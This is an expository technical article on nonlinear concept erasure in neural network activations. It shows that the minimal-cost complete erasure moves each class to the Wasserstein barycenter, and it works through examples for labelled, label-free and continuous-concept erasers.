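# Optimal Transport as the Minimal-Cost Route to Nonlinear Concept Erasure

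## Concept erasure and optimal transport: the background

Concept erasure edits a neural network's activations so that a chosen concept, such as a writer's gender or a word's part of speech, can no longer be read from them. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Optimal transport, an older subject, is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. It applies to concept erasure because erasing a concept completely means making several distributions of activations identical, and transport theory gives a lower bound on how far the activations must move.

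### Concepts in activations

$X$ denotes the activation and $Z$ the concept label. Erasure aims to remove information about $Z$ from $X$. For a collection of short biographies, $Z$ might be the gender of the person described. For each value of $Z$, the activations of inputs with that label have a distribution, called the class-conditional distribution. If these distributions differ at all, the activation carries information about the label and in that sense encodes the concept, even if no neuron or direction is devoted to it.

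The usual tool for finding such a difference is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) starts from a well-known weakness of probes. A probe's success shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but it is not evidence that the network uses it. Under some conditions, a probe beats chance even on linguistically meaningless noise. The paper proposes removing the information and measuring the effect. For example, one can remove the part of speech from the activation for the word "ran", feed the edited vector to the layer that predicts words, and measure how much the predictions change.

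This only works if the edit removes the concept and little else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods for AI safety, lists this as an assumption of the technique, along with the assumption that a probe can decode the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) checks it with two controls. One compares the edit with a random projection to see whether removing arbitrary directions does as much harm. The other gives the true label back to the edited model to see whether its performance recovers.

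The second reason for erasing concepts is to limit bias. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes a typical pipeline that erases gender from the representations, then trains a second classifier on what remains, such as one for sentiment, in the hope that its predictions no longer depend on gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give the same motive for erasure in pretrained language models, which often encode demographic and social attributes.

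Both uses rely on a fact explained in *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a linear erasure method of the same name. A model can use a concept only if its hidden states share information with the concept label $Z$, and later computation cannot add information about $Z$ that its input lacked. So if a layer's activations contain no information about $Z$, neither does anything computed from them alone.

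### A cloud inside a ring

Suppose an activation had only two entries, so that each input is a point in the plane. Points of the first class are spread evenly over a disk of radius 1 centred on the origin, and points of the second class are spread evenly around a thin ring of radius 2 with the same centre. The two classes are equally common. Any probe that computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and compares it with 2 separates them without error.

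A linear probe computes a score $b + w\cdot x$, and training normally picks $b$ and $w$ to minimise a convex loss such as the logistic loss. Here training gives $w=0$, by an argument from *LEACE*. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). Because the score is linear, that average score is the score of the class mean. Both class means are at the origin, so no linear probe can do better than one that gives every dot the same score. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear probe beats a constant under any convex loss, all the class means coincide. The literature calls this condition linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a logistic probe fitted under this condition gives a constant score, so its AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance, is exactly 0.5 on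 the data used for fitting.

The word "convex" matters because a linear rule can still partly distinguish the ring from the disk. Suppose a rule labels everything to the right of the line $x_1=1$ as "ring" and everything else as "disk". It is right about the whole disk and a third of the ring (the arc within 60 degrees of the axis on either side), which gives it two thirds accuracy. Minimising a convex loss does not lead to this rule. Linear erasure therefore means removal that defeats linear probes trained in the ordinary way, with no guarantee about other probes.

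Complete erasure asks for more. Call any map that turns an activation $X$ into an edited activation $X'$ an eraser. Erasure is complete when $X'$ is statistically independent of $Z$, or equivalently when all the class-conditional distributions of $X'$ are the same distribution. For two equally common classes with distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, it is easy to see why nothing weaker will do. A probe that answers "class 1" on a region $A$ and "class 0" elsewhere has accuracy

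$$\tfrac12 P_1(A) + \tfrac12\bigl(1-P_0(A)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\bigr).$$

The largest value of $P_1(A)-P_0(A)$ over all regions is the total variation between the two distributions. It determines the accuracy of the best possible probe, which does no better than guessing only when the total variation is zero. In the picture, the difference is 1/3 for the half-plane and 1 for the region beyond radius 1.5.

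Nobody has the best possible probe, so researchers train particular ones and report leakage, which is how much better than guessing a probe still predicts the concept after erasure. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), for example, measures linear leakage with a linear probe, then trains a small neural network on the edited activations and scores it on held-out data. It also fits separate linear probes within each class of the main task, where a concept may be easier to recover. Low leakage only shows that the probes tried recovered little of the concept, and a stronger probe may still recover more.

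An eraser that sets every activation to zero eliminates leakage but also destroys all other information, so erasure methods are also judged on utility, which is how well information other than the concept can still be read after the edit. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) observes that tests of erasure in this literature are paired with a check that the representation is not otherwise damaged. Low leakage and high utility often conflict, partly because of the data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that if the content worth keeping is statistically tied to the concept, part of that content reveals the concept, so no method can keep all of the content while fully erasing the concept. For example, if most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a representation that preserves profession perfectly also preserves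 much of the information about gender.

Measuring utility requires choosing a task. The edit cost, defined as the mean squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\|X'-X\|^2$ between original and edited activations, requires no task, and *LEACE* uses it to measure the size of an edit. Finding the complete erasure with the lowest edit cost is a transport problem. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) states this problem for an eraser that receives both the activation and its label. Given the class-conditional distributions, the problem is to find a common target distribution, and a map from each class onto that target, that together minimize the expected edit cost.

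### Maps, couplings and distance

Gaspard Monge posed the original transport problem in an eighteenth-century memoir on earthworks. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives the modern form. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two distributions. A transport map $T$ moves $\alpha$ exactly onto $\beta$: if $x$ follows $\alpha$, then $T(x)$ follows $\beta$. Formally, $\beta(B)=\alpha(\{x : T(x)\in B\})$ for every region $B$. If moving a unit of mass costs the squared distance it travels, Monge's problem is

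$$\inf_{T}\int \|x-T(x)\|^2\,d\alpha(x),$$

where $T$ ranges over all such maps.

A map sends each point to one place, so it cannot split mass. Suppose a sample holds five distinct activations, three from men and two from women. Within its class, each man's activation carries mass 1/3 and each woman's carries 1/2. No map takes the men's distribution onto the women's, because thirds cannot add up to a half, or the women's onto the men's, because a half is larger than a third. Quirke and Belrose mention an extreme case, in which a single point must become a bell curve, and they assume that suitable maps exist for real datasets.

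Leonid Kantorovich, whose interest was economic planning, removed the obstacle by letting mass split. In place of a map he used a coupling, a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from source point $x_i$ to target point $y_j$. Each row must sum to the mass available at $x_i$, and each column to the mass required at $y_j$. The problem is then to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2$$

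over all such tables. At least one always exists, since every source point can spread its mass over all the targets in proportion to what they need. Both the cost and the constraints are linear in $P$, which makes this a linear programme. In the sample of five people, two of the men can go whole to one woman each while the third man's mass splits into two sixths. For continuous distributions the table becomes a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(x,y)$, with $\alpha$ as the distribution of $x$ and $\beta$ as the distribution of $y$.

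The square root of the least cost is the Wasserstein distance $W_2$:

$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\min_{\pi}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y).$$

It is a distance in the strict sense: symmetric, zero only when the two distributions are equal, and subject to the triangle inequality. Peyré also shows that it separates into two parts. If $m_\alpha$ and $m_\beta$ are the means, and $\alpha^0$ and $\beta^0$ are the same distributions shifted so that both means are zero, then

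$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\|m_\alpha-m_\beta\|^2+W_2(\alpha^0,\beta^0)^2.$$

Equal means, the condition for linear erasure, make the first term vanish. They put no limit on the second.

For squared distance, Yann Brenier's theorem gives the standard conditions under which splitting mass is unnecessary. If $\alpha$ has a density and both distributions have finite second moments, then there is exactly one optimal map, up to a set of points with no mass. This map is the gradient of a convex function, $T=\nabla\varphi$, and no coupling does better.

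Part of the reason is visible from two points. If $x$ goes to $T(x)$ and $x'$ goes to $T(x')$, exchanging the two destinations cannot be cheaper, and expanding the squares turns this into

$$\bigl(T(x)-T(x')\bigr)\cdot(x-x')\ \ge\ 0.$$

On a line, this means that $T$ never reverses the order of two points. In higher dimensions, the gradient condition is stricter than the inequality. For example, rotating the plane by 30 degrees satisfies the inequality for every pair of points, but this rotation is not the gradient of any function, so it is not an optimal map.

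The optimal map from the disk to the ring pushes each point straight outward until it reaches the ring. This map is $T(x)=2x/\|x\|$, the gradient of the convex function $2\|x\|$. A point at distance $r$ from the centre travels $2-r$. In an evenly filled disk the mean of $r$ is 2/3 and the mean of $r^2$ is 1/2, so the average squared distance, $W_2^2$, is $4-\tfrac83+\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{6}$, even though the two classes have the same mean. From ring to disk, the optimal coupling uses the same pairs in reverse, so each point of the ring has to spread its mass along a whole radius, which no map can do. Brenier's theorem does not apply in this direction because the ring is a curve and has no density in the plane.

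### Barycenters, and what happens on a line

Erasure needs a common destination for all the classes. Suppose the classes have distributions $P_1,\dots,P_k$ and occur with frequencies $p_1,\dots,p_k$. Their barycenter is the distribution $\nu$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} p_z\,W_2(P_z,\nu)^2 .$$

Martial Agueh and Guillaume Carlier introduced this definition in 2011. For squared distance, a barycenter exists whenever the classes have finite second moments, and it is unique if at least one class has a density.

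For two classes with frequencies $1-t$ and $t$, moving every piece of the first class a fraction $t$ along its optimal path to the second gives the barycenter. The minimum is then $t(1-t)\,W_2(P_1,P_2)^2$. For the disk and the ring, at equal frequencies, a dot in the disk at distance $r$ from the center moves to distance $(r+2)/2$. The barycenter is a band between radius 1 and radius 1.5, and the minimum is 11/24.

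On the real line all of this reduces to sorting. The quantile function $Q_\alpha(r)$ is the smallest value $x$ such that at least a fraction $r$ of the mass of $\alpha$ lies at or below $x$. The optimal coupling matches equal quantiles, the lowest tenth with the lowest tenth and so on up, because any pair of crossing assignments gets cheaper, or at least no dearer, when uncrossed. If $\alpha$ has no single points with positive mass, the optimal map is $T(x)=Q_\beta(F_\alpha(x))$, where $F_\alpha(x)$ is the fraction of $\alpha$ at or below $x$. In every case with finite second moments,

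$$W_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\int_0^1\bigl(Q_\alpha(r)-Q_\beta(r)\bigr)^2\,dr .$$

At each level $r$, the weighted average of the class quantiles $Q_z(r)$ minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to them, so the barycenter's quantile function is $\sum_z p_z Q_z(r)$.

Take two classes of three equally weighted points each.

| Rank | Class A | Class B | Barycenter, classes equally common | Barycenter, A three times as common |
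|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Highest | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose one class has the values 2, 3 and 4, and the other has 0, 1 and 8. Both have mean 3, so a linear probe trained on a convex loss can do no better than a constant prediction. Under squared distance, matching the points in order has a mean transport cost of $(4+4+16)/3=8$. Sending 2 to 1 and 3 to 0 instead raises the cost to $26/3$, about 8.7. Moving either class to the equal-weight barycenter, with values 1, 2 and 6, has a cost of $(1+1+4)/3=2$.

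The barycenter is a better common target than the pooled data, the mixture that puts a sixth of the mass on each of the six points. Moving either class to the mixture has a transport cost of $22/6$, about 3.7. The mixture averages probabilities and keeps the original points, whereas the barycenter averages positions. Here the barycenter puts mass on 6, a value that occurs in neither class.

In one dimension, when the distributions have no point masses, applying the optimal map from a first distribution to a second and then the optimal map from the second to a third gives the optimal map from the first to the third. This does not hold in general in higher dimensions. Peyré shows that it already fails for Gaussian distributions in the plane, because the combined map can contain a rotation or a shear, and then it is no longer the gradient of a convex function.

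## Why the cheapest complete erasure moves every class to the barycenter

A labelled eraser receives the concept label of each input as well as its activation. Among labelled erasers that achieve complete erasure, the cheapest one moves every class to the barycenter of the class-conditional distributions, weighted by how common the classes are. In symbols,

$$\min_{X'\perp Z}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X'-X\|^2\;=\;\min_{\nu}\ \sum_z p_z\,W_2(P_z,\nu)^2 ,$$

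where $X'\perp Z$ means that the edited activation is independent of the label, $P_z$ is the distribution of class $z$ and $p_z$ its frequency. No eraser of any kind can erase the concept completely for less.

### Any common distribution erases the concept

Requiring complete erasure barely constrains where the activations should go. Saillenfest (2026) observes in *MUtE* that infinitely many maps achieve it, including one that sends every activation to the same constant. Saillenfest's method targets a standard Gaussian for every class, a bell curve with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) maps each class one-to-one onto a common distribution that can be any permutation of the classes' own distributions.

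All of these targets remove the concept equally well, but they differ in how far the activations must move. Lipnick, Tabak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Monge optimal transport barycenter problem* that a reference distribution chosen in advance may be far from all the classes, whereas the barycenter is by definition the distribution closest to them.

### The proof

Take any eraser that achieves complete erasure. Independence means that $X'$ has the same distribution in every class. Call that distribution $Q$.

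Now look at a single class $z$. Its activations have distribution $P_z$, their edited versions have distribution $Q$, and the eraser pairs each activation with its edited version. This pairing is a coupling of $P_z$ and $Q$, though perhaps not a good one. Since $W_2^2$ is the least mean squared distance that any coupling achieves,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|X'-X\|^2 \,\big|\, Z=z\bigr]\ \ge\ W_2(P_z,Q)^2 .$$

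Averaging over the classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X'-X\|^2\ \ge\ \sum_z p_z\,W_2(P_z,Q)^2\ \ge\ \min_\nu \sum_z p_z\,W_2(P_z,\nu)^2 .$$

The second inequality holds because $Q$ is only one of the candidates for $\nu$. The barycenter is the distribution that attains the minimum on the right, which proves the lower bound.

To reach the bound, let $\nu^*$ be the barycenter, let $T_z$ be the optimal map from $P_z$ to $\nu^*$, and apply $T_z$ to every activation with label $z$. Every class then has distribution $\nu^*$, so $X'$ is independent of $Z$. The mean squared displacement in class $z$ is exactly $W_2(P_z,\nu^*)^2$, and both inequalities become equalities.

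Lipnick and colleagues prove the same result by showing that a statistical problem (find the lowest-cost map whose output is independent of $z$) is equivalent to a geometrical one (find the distribution closest to all the classes). They argue by contradiction. If another map achieved independence at a lower cost, it would couple every class to a common distribution at a lower cost than the barycenter does, so the barycenter would not be the minimiser.

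### What the result depends on

The lower bound requires almost no assumptions. It holds whether or not the eraser sees the label, and whether the eraser is a formula or a trained network. Reaching the bound requires more assumptions.

The eraser needs the label because, where two classes overlap, $T_0$ and $T_1$ usually send the same activation to different places. An eraser that takes only the activation as input cannot do both, so in general it cannot reach the bound.

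Brenier's theorem gives the maps $T_z$ if every class has a density. *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015) gives a slightly weaker condition, that each class puts no mass on sets of lower dimension than the space. It is not enough for one class to satisfy this condition. In the example of the disk and the ring, only the disk has a density. The optimal coupling from the ring to the barycenter splits the mass at every point of the ring, so no map can attain the bound.

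A randomised eraser can follow the optimal coupling even where it splits the mass at a point, by picking one of the destinations at random with the coupling's probabilities. For each point of the ring, it draws a radius $r$ at random from the distribution of radii in the disk and moves the point along its ray to distance $(r+2)/2$ from the centre. The cost is the same as the coupling's, so the bound is still exact.

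Strictly speaking, language-model activations always need this treatment. Saillenfest notes that texts are discrete, so an encoder turns them into isolated points with positive mass, and assumes that some smoothing has given the points a density. A finite sample has the same problem. In the earlier sample of three men and two women, an optimal coupling splits one man's mass in half. A randomised eraser would send his activation to one of two places with equal probability, and each woman's to one place with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3.

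The same proof works for other cost functions, with the least transport cost in place of $W_2^2$, but the best target changes. Suppose the cost is plain distance and one of two classes is more common. Then the best common target is the distribution of the more common class, so only the rarer class moves. Squared distance penalises long moves disproportionately, so both classes move and meet somewhere in between.

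### The cost for two classes

For two classes, the minimum is the product of the class frequencies and $W_2^2$, and one identity is enough to prove it. Take a point $x_0$ from class 0, a point $x_1$ from class 1 and any third point $y$, and write $m=p_0x_0+p_1x_1$ for the weighted mean. Expanding the squares gives

$$p_0\|x_0-y\|^2+p_1\|x_1-y\|^2=\|y-m\|^2+p_0p_1\|x_0-x_1\|^2 .$$

Suppose both classes move to some target $Q$ by optimal couplings. Each target point $y$ then has partners in both classes, and joining the two couplings at $y$ produces triples $(x_0,x_1,y)$. (Transport theorists call the result that permits this the gluing lemma.) Average the identity over the triples. The left side becomes the edit cost. On the right, the first term is at least zero, and the second is at least $p_0p_1W_2(P_0,P_1)^2$, because the triples also couple the two classes with each other. So no target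 costs less than

$$p_0\,p_1\,W_2(P_0,P_1)^2 .$$

Coupling the two classes optimally and moving both members of each pair to their weighted mean $m$ achieves this value. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, identify the resulting distribution with McCann's earlier interpolation and present their barycenter as its extension to more than two distributions.

Class 0 moves a fraction $p_1$ of the distance between the classes and class 1 moves a fraction $p_0$, so the rarer class moves further. If 10% of the inputs belong to class 1, they move nine tenths of the way and the other 90% move one tenth. The edit cost is then $0.09\,W_2^2$, only slightly less than the $0.10\,W_2^2$ for moving the rare class all the way onto the common one. The barycenter reduces the edit cost most when the classes are equally common, where it is half that of moving one class onto the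 other.

### A worked example with two Gaussians

Let class 0 have the distribution $N(0,1)$ and class 1 the distribution $N(2,9)$, where the second number is the variance, and let the classes be equally common. The standard deviations are 1 and 3. On the line, the optimal map between two Gaussians stretches and shifts. Here it is $T(x)=2+3x$, and

$$W_2^2=(0-2)^2+(1-3)^2=8 .$$

The two-class formula gives a minimum edit cost of $\tfrac14\cdot 8=2$. The barycenter lies halfway along each path, so class 0 moves by $x\mapsto 1+2x$ and class 1 by $x\mapsto 1+\tfrac23(x-2)$. Both classes become $N(1,4)$, each with a mean squared displacement of 2. The barycenter's standard deviation, 2, is the average of the classes' standard deviations, 1 and 3. Moving both classes to a Gaussian with the same mean but the average variance, 5, would cost slightly more, about 2.06.

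| Edit | Class 0 afterwards | Class 1 afterwards | Edit cost | Complete erasure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move both classes to the barycenter | $N(1,4)$ | $N(1,4)$ | 2 | Yes |
| Move class 1 onto class 0 | $N(0,1)$ | $N(0,1)$ | 4 | Yes |
| Move class 0 onto class 1 | $N(2,9)$ | $N(2,9)$ | 4 | Yes |
| Send everything to the overall mean | the point 1 | the point 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Match the means only | $N(1,1)$ | $N(1,9)$ | 1 | No |

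A standard Gaussian target, the kind that Saillenfest uses, costs 4 in this example, because class 0 already has that distribution and class 1 makes the whole journey. (Saillenfest's aim is to keep the maps invertible, not to minimise the edit cost.)

Matching the means takes half the transport cost of complete erasure but lowers the best possible probe's accuracy only from about 78% to about 74%. Because the variances are still 1 and 9, a probe can reach 74% by answering "class 0" for every value within about 1.57 of the common mean and "class 1" otherwise. The other half of the transport cost goes to removing the remaining 24 points above chance.

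On the line, aiming every class at $Q$ instead of the barycenter $\nu^*$ adds exactly $W_2(Q,\nu^*)^2$ to the edit cost. In the example, aiming at the single point 1 adds 4, which accounts for the difference between 6 and 2. In higher dimensions the increase is at most $W_2(Q,\nu^*)^2$. This bound follows from coupling $Q$ optimally with the barycenter and letting $y$ in the identity above be the partner of $m$. A small error in the target therefore adds little to the edit cost. A wrong target causes no leakage as long as every class lands on it, but if the classes land on different distributions, the label leaks, however close each one is to the barycenter.

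### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than concept erasure in language models. Tabak and Trigila (2016), in *Explanation of variability and removal of confounding factors from data*, start from batch effects in biology. Laboratories run large experiments in batches, and measurements from different batches differ for reasons unrelated to the biology. If a statistician can tell from a measurement which batch it came from, the batches have different distributions. Removing the batch effect therefore means finding one map per batch so that all batches end up with the same distribution. To preserve the rest of the variability, Tabak and Trigila choose the maps and the target distribution that distort the data least, and that target is the barycenter. They suggest calling the procedure "supervised unlearning" because the labels are known and the aim is to remove every trace of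 them.

They also derive the one-dimensional formula behind the worked example. If each class $k$ has mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the maps may only stretch and shift, then the best common mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ are the weighted averages of the $m_k$ and the $\sigma_k$, and the least cost is

$$\sum_k p_k\bigl[(m_k-\bar m)^2+(\sigma_k-\bar\sigma)^2\bigr].$$

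This is the variance of the class means plus the variance of the class standard deviations, each of which is 1 in the example. Stretching and shifting achieves complete erasure for Gaussian classes, but may equalise only the mean and the spread for other shapes. Tabak and Trigila call this method a "poor man" solution, and call shifting only the means a "poorest man" solution.

Their main demonstration uses more than a decade of hourly temperatures from 48 weather stations, all but one in the United States. For each station, they remove the effects of the hour and the season, along with any steady trend. At Boulder, Colorado, the daily and yearly cycles disappear from the edited series, while the weather systems that pass through every five days or so remain. An eraser should behave this way, but maps this simple cannot guarantee that the edited data are independent of the removed factors.

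*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) used a similar construction in fairness research, moving two groups to their weighted barycenter. Quirke and Belrose bring the argument to concept erasure, observing that the connection to Monge's problem is immediate once the eraser may depend on the label. They also say it is easy to see that an exact solution would leave no information about the label. They treat this solution as an ideal, and the eraser they build, QLEACE, equalises only means and covariances.

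### More than two classes

With $k$ classes the proof is unchanged, but the cost is harder to calculate. Agueh and Carlier show that the barycenter problem is equivalent to a transport problem that involves all the classes at once. One forms groups of $k$ points, one from each class, and sends every member of a group to the group's weighted mean $\bar x$. The cost of a group is

$$\sum_i p_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2=\sum_{i<j}p_ip_j\|x_i-x_j\|^2 ,$$

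and the best grouping makes the average of this as small as possible. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues use the same idea for a short proof that a barycenter exists. If the classes have finite second moments, some grouping attains the minimum, and the weighted means of its groups form a barycenter.

Adding up the two-class formula over all pairs gives $\sum_{i<j}p_ip_jW_2(P_i,P_j)^2$, which is only a lower bound on the cost, because a grouping that is best for one pair of classes may be bad for another. Suppose three equally common classes each put half their mass on each of two opposite points of the unit circle, and the three diameters lie 60 degrees apart. For any two classes, the best coupling pairs each point with a neighbour 60 degrees away, at squared distance 1, so every $W_2^2$ is 1 and the sum is $3\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac13$. But if a group takes one point from each class, its three points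 cannot all lie within 60 degrees of one another. In the best groups, two of the squared distances are 1 and the third is 3, so the true minimum is $\tfrac19(1+1+3)=\tfrac59$.

The sum over pairs is still useful because the true minimum is at most twice that sum. If we pick a class at random, according to the class frequencies, and move all the others onto it, the expected cost is exactly twice the sum. So for at least one class, moving the others onto it costs no more than that. In the example, moving two classes onto the third costs $\tfrac23$.

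### Continuous concepts

Some concepts, such as a writer's age or a toxicity score, take a continuous range of values. The sum over classes then becomes an average over the distribution $\gamma$ of the concept label, and the least cost is

$$\min_\nu\int W_2(P_z,\nu)^2\,d\gamma(z).$$

Lipnick and colleagues prove their equivalence for discrete labels, continuous labels and mixtures of the two. The minimiser is called a population barycenter. Kim and Pass (2014) study such barycenters on compact curved spaces in *Wasserstein Barycenters over Riemannian manifolds*. They prove that the barycenter is unique when a positive share of the distributions have densities, which is the counterpart of requiring at least one class to have a density.

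The worked example extends easily. Let $z$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the activations at $z$ have the distribution $N(2z,(1+2z)^2)$. At the ends of the range these are the two classes from before, $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,9)$. The barycenter is again $N(1,4)$, and the eraser is

$$T_z(x)=1+\frac{2\,(x-2z)}{1+2z}.$$

The means and standard deviations each have a variance of $\tfrac13$, so the edit cost is $\tfrac23$ instead of 2. The cost is lower because most inputs now lie between the extremes and move a shorter distance.

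One might instead divide the range into bins and treat each bin as a class. With two bins, the eraser applies the same map at $z=0$ as at $z=0.49$, where the activations have a different distribution, so the result is independent of the bin but still depends on $z$. Narrower bins reduce this dependence. *Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015) shows that if a sequence of families of distributions converges to a family with a unique barycenter, their barycenters converge to that barycenter. So the target for the binned concept approaches the right one as the bins shrink, provided that the activations have similar distributions at nearby values of $z$.

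But narrow bins contain few inputs. In the extreme case every input has its own value of $z$, and each distribution has to be estimated from a single activation. Tabak and Trigila call estimation from one sample hopeless and require the map to vary smoothly with $z$, so that each estimate also draws on inputs with similar values. In one small synthetic test, on data generated to suit their method, the mean and spread both depend on a continuous $z$, and the data are divided into three groups that differ only in their values of $z$. With 1,000 points, both their method and standard analysis of covariance correctly find no other difference. With 20 points, analysis of covariance wrongly finds that the effect of $z$ depends on the group, while their filtered data show no significant difference between the groups.

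Lipnick and colleagues avoid estimating a separate distribution for each $z$ by using the fact that two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one is uncorrelated with every bounded function of the other. Their algorithm chooses a finite family of functions of each variable, finds the combinations with the strongest correlations, and moves the data to weaken those correlations while penalising the distance moved. With $n$ data points, the remaining correlations must fall below $0.2/\sqrt n$, a fifth of the typical chance correlation between independent variables. The moved data may still depend on $z$ in ways that the chosen functions cannot express.

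Guarantees for nearly complete erasure are also weaker when the concept is continuous. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, measure what remains by the mutual information $I$ between $X'$ and $Z$, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. For a discrete concept, the total variation between the edited activations of any class $z$ and those of the whole population is at most $\sqrt{I/(2p_z)}$, where $p_z$ is the probability of the class. This bound doesn't apply to a single value of a continuous concept, which has probability zero. The average total variation is still at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, and the share of inputs whose value of $z$ has a total variation of $\tau$ or more is at most $I/(2\tau^2)$. If erasing age leaves $I=0.005$, measured with natural logarithms, the average is at most 0.05, but up to 1% of people could have ages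 at which the total variation is still 0.5.

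## Erasing a concept when its label is unknown

An eraser can reach the barycenter bound only if it is given the concept label of every input. Researchers usually have labels for the data they use to fit an eraser, but rarely for the text that a deployed model processes. For example, they usually don't know the gender of the person who wrote a prompt. A label-free eraser uses only the activation. It can still erase a concept completely, but usually at a higher edit cost, and in some cases only by destroying all other information in the activation.

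### One rule for every class

A label-free eraser has a single rule $K$ for all classes, where $K(B\mid x)$ is the probability that activation $x$ ends up in region $B$. (For a deterministic map, this probability is always 0 or 1.) Erasure is complete if there is one distribution $Q$ such that

$$\int K(B\mid x)\,dP_z(x)=Q(B)\quad\text{for every class } z \text{ and every region } B.$$

Gazdieva, Sokolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simultaneous Neural Optimal Transport* that giving the pooled data the distribution $Q$ is not enough to erase the concept, because the classes could still occupy different parts of $Q$, where a probe could tell them apart.

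The barycenter bound also applies to erasers that don't use the label. *Simultaneous optimal transport* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) develops a general theory of moving several distributions with one rule. In this theory, the rules that work for all classes at once are the intersection of the sets of rules that work for each class. Restricting the choice to this intersection cannot lower the minimum transport cost.

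When the classes do not overlap, the minimum cost is the same with and without the label, because the activation determines the label. The eraser can therefore apply the map for the right class. For the disk and the ring, the distance from the centre determines the class.

A finite sample may not show that the classes overlap. Real-valued activations almost never repeat, so the classes in a sample hardly ever share a point. A lookup table could therefore store the label of every activation in the sample, but it would give no information about the label of a new input.

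### Two activations and two classes

Suppose the activation can only be 0 or 1, and the two classes are equally common. The activation is 0 with probability 3/4 in class 0 and 1/4 in class 1. The best probe predicts class 0 from a 0 and class 1 from a 1, and is right 75% of the time.

Turning one class into the other requires moving half the mass a distance of 1, so $W_2^2=\tfrac12$ and the labelled cost is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=0.125$. The barycenter puts a quarter of its mass on 0, half on 1/2 and a quarter on 1. In class 0, the eraser moves a random two thirds of the zeros to 1/2 and leaves the other values unchanged. In class 1, it does the same to the ones. Some information survives, because an edited value of 0 or 1 still identifies the original activation.

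Without the label, let $K_0$ be the distribution of outputs for an activation of 0, and $K_1$ the distribution for an activation of 1. Complete erasure requires

$$\tfrac34K_0+\tfrac14K_1=\tfrac14K_0+\tfrac34K_1,$$

which is only possible if $K_0=K_1$. The eraser has to treat both activations alike, so its output carries no information about the input. The cheapest such rule sends both points to 1/2, at a cost of 0.25. Removing a concept that the best probe reads with 75% accuracy therefore costs twice as much as it would with the label and leaves nothing behind.

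### When some information can survive

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, give a general condition for when this happens. Take a function of the activation and a function of the label, each with mean zero and variance one, and choose them so that their correlation is as large as possible. The square of that correlation is the first principal inertia component. Further components come from further pairs of functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there is one component fewer than the smaller of the two numbers of possible values. A concept with two values has only one component, the share of the label's variance that the activation explains:

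$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

In the two-point example, $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X]$ is either 1/4 or 3/4, so $\lambda=\tfrac1{16}\big/\tfrac14=\tfrac14$.

When activations and labels both take finitely many values, Calmon and colleagues prove that a label-free rule can erase the label completely and still keep some information if and only if the smallest component is zero or the activation has more possible values than the label. In either case, some function $f$ of the activation is not identically zero but averages to zero within every class. The eraser can then output 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon f(x)$, for some small $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. Every class produces a 1 half the time, but the output still depends on the activation. The two-point example meets neither condition, since $\tfrac34f(0)+\tfrac14f(1)=0$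 and $\tfrac14f(0)+\tfrac34f(1)=0$ together force $f$ to be zero.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats this as the condition for perfect erasure. A constant output always erases the concept perfectly, though, so the condition actually determines whether any other information can survive. The paper also assumes that no activation can occur in more than one class. This is a strong assumption for real embeddings, since it implies that an ideal probe would predict the concept without error.

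Language-model activations have far more possible values than gender has, so some information can nearly always survive. How much the edit costs is a separate question. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, study it as a problem of releasing data without revealing a private variable. In one of their examples, class 0 covers the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and class 1 covers the interval from 0 to 2 evenly. If the classes are equally common, the best label-free eraser is

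$$x\mapsto x+\tfrac14\ \text{ for } x\le 1,\qquad x\mapsto x-\tfrac34\ \text{ for } x>1 .$$

Both classes end up evenly spread between 1/4 and 5/4, so erasure is complete even though the classes overlap. The cost is 3/16, compared with 1/12 for an eraser that is given the label.

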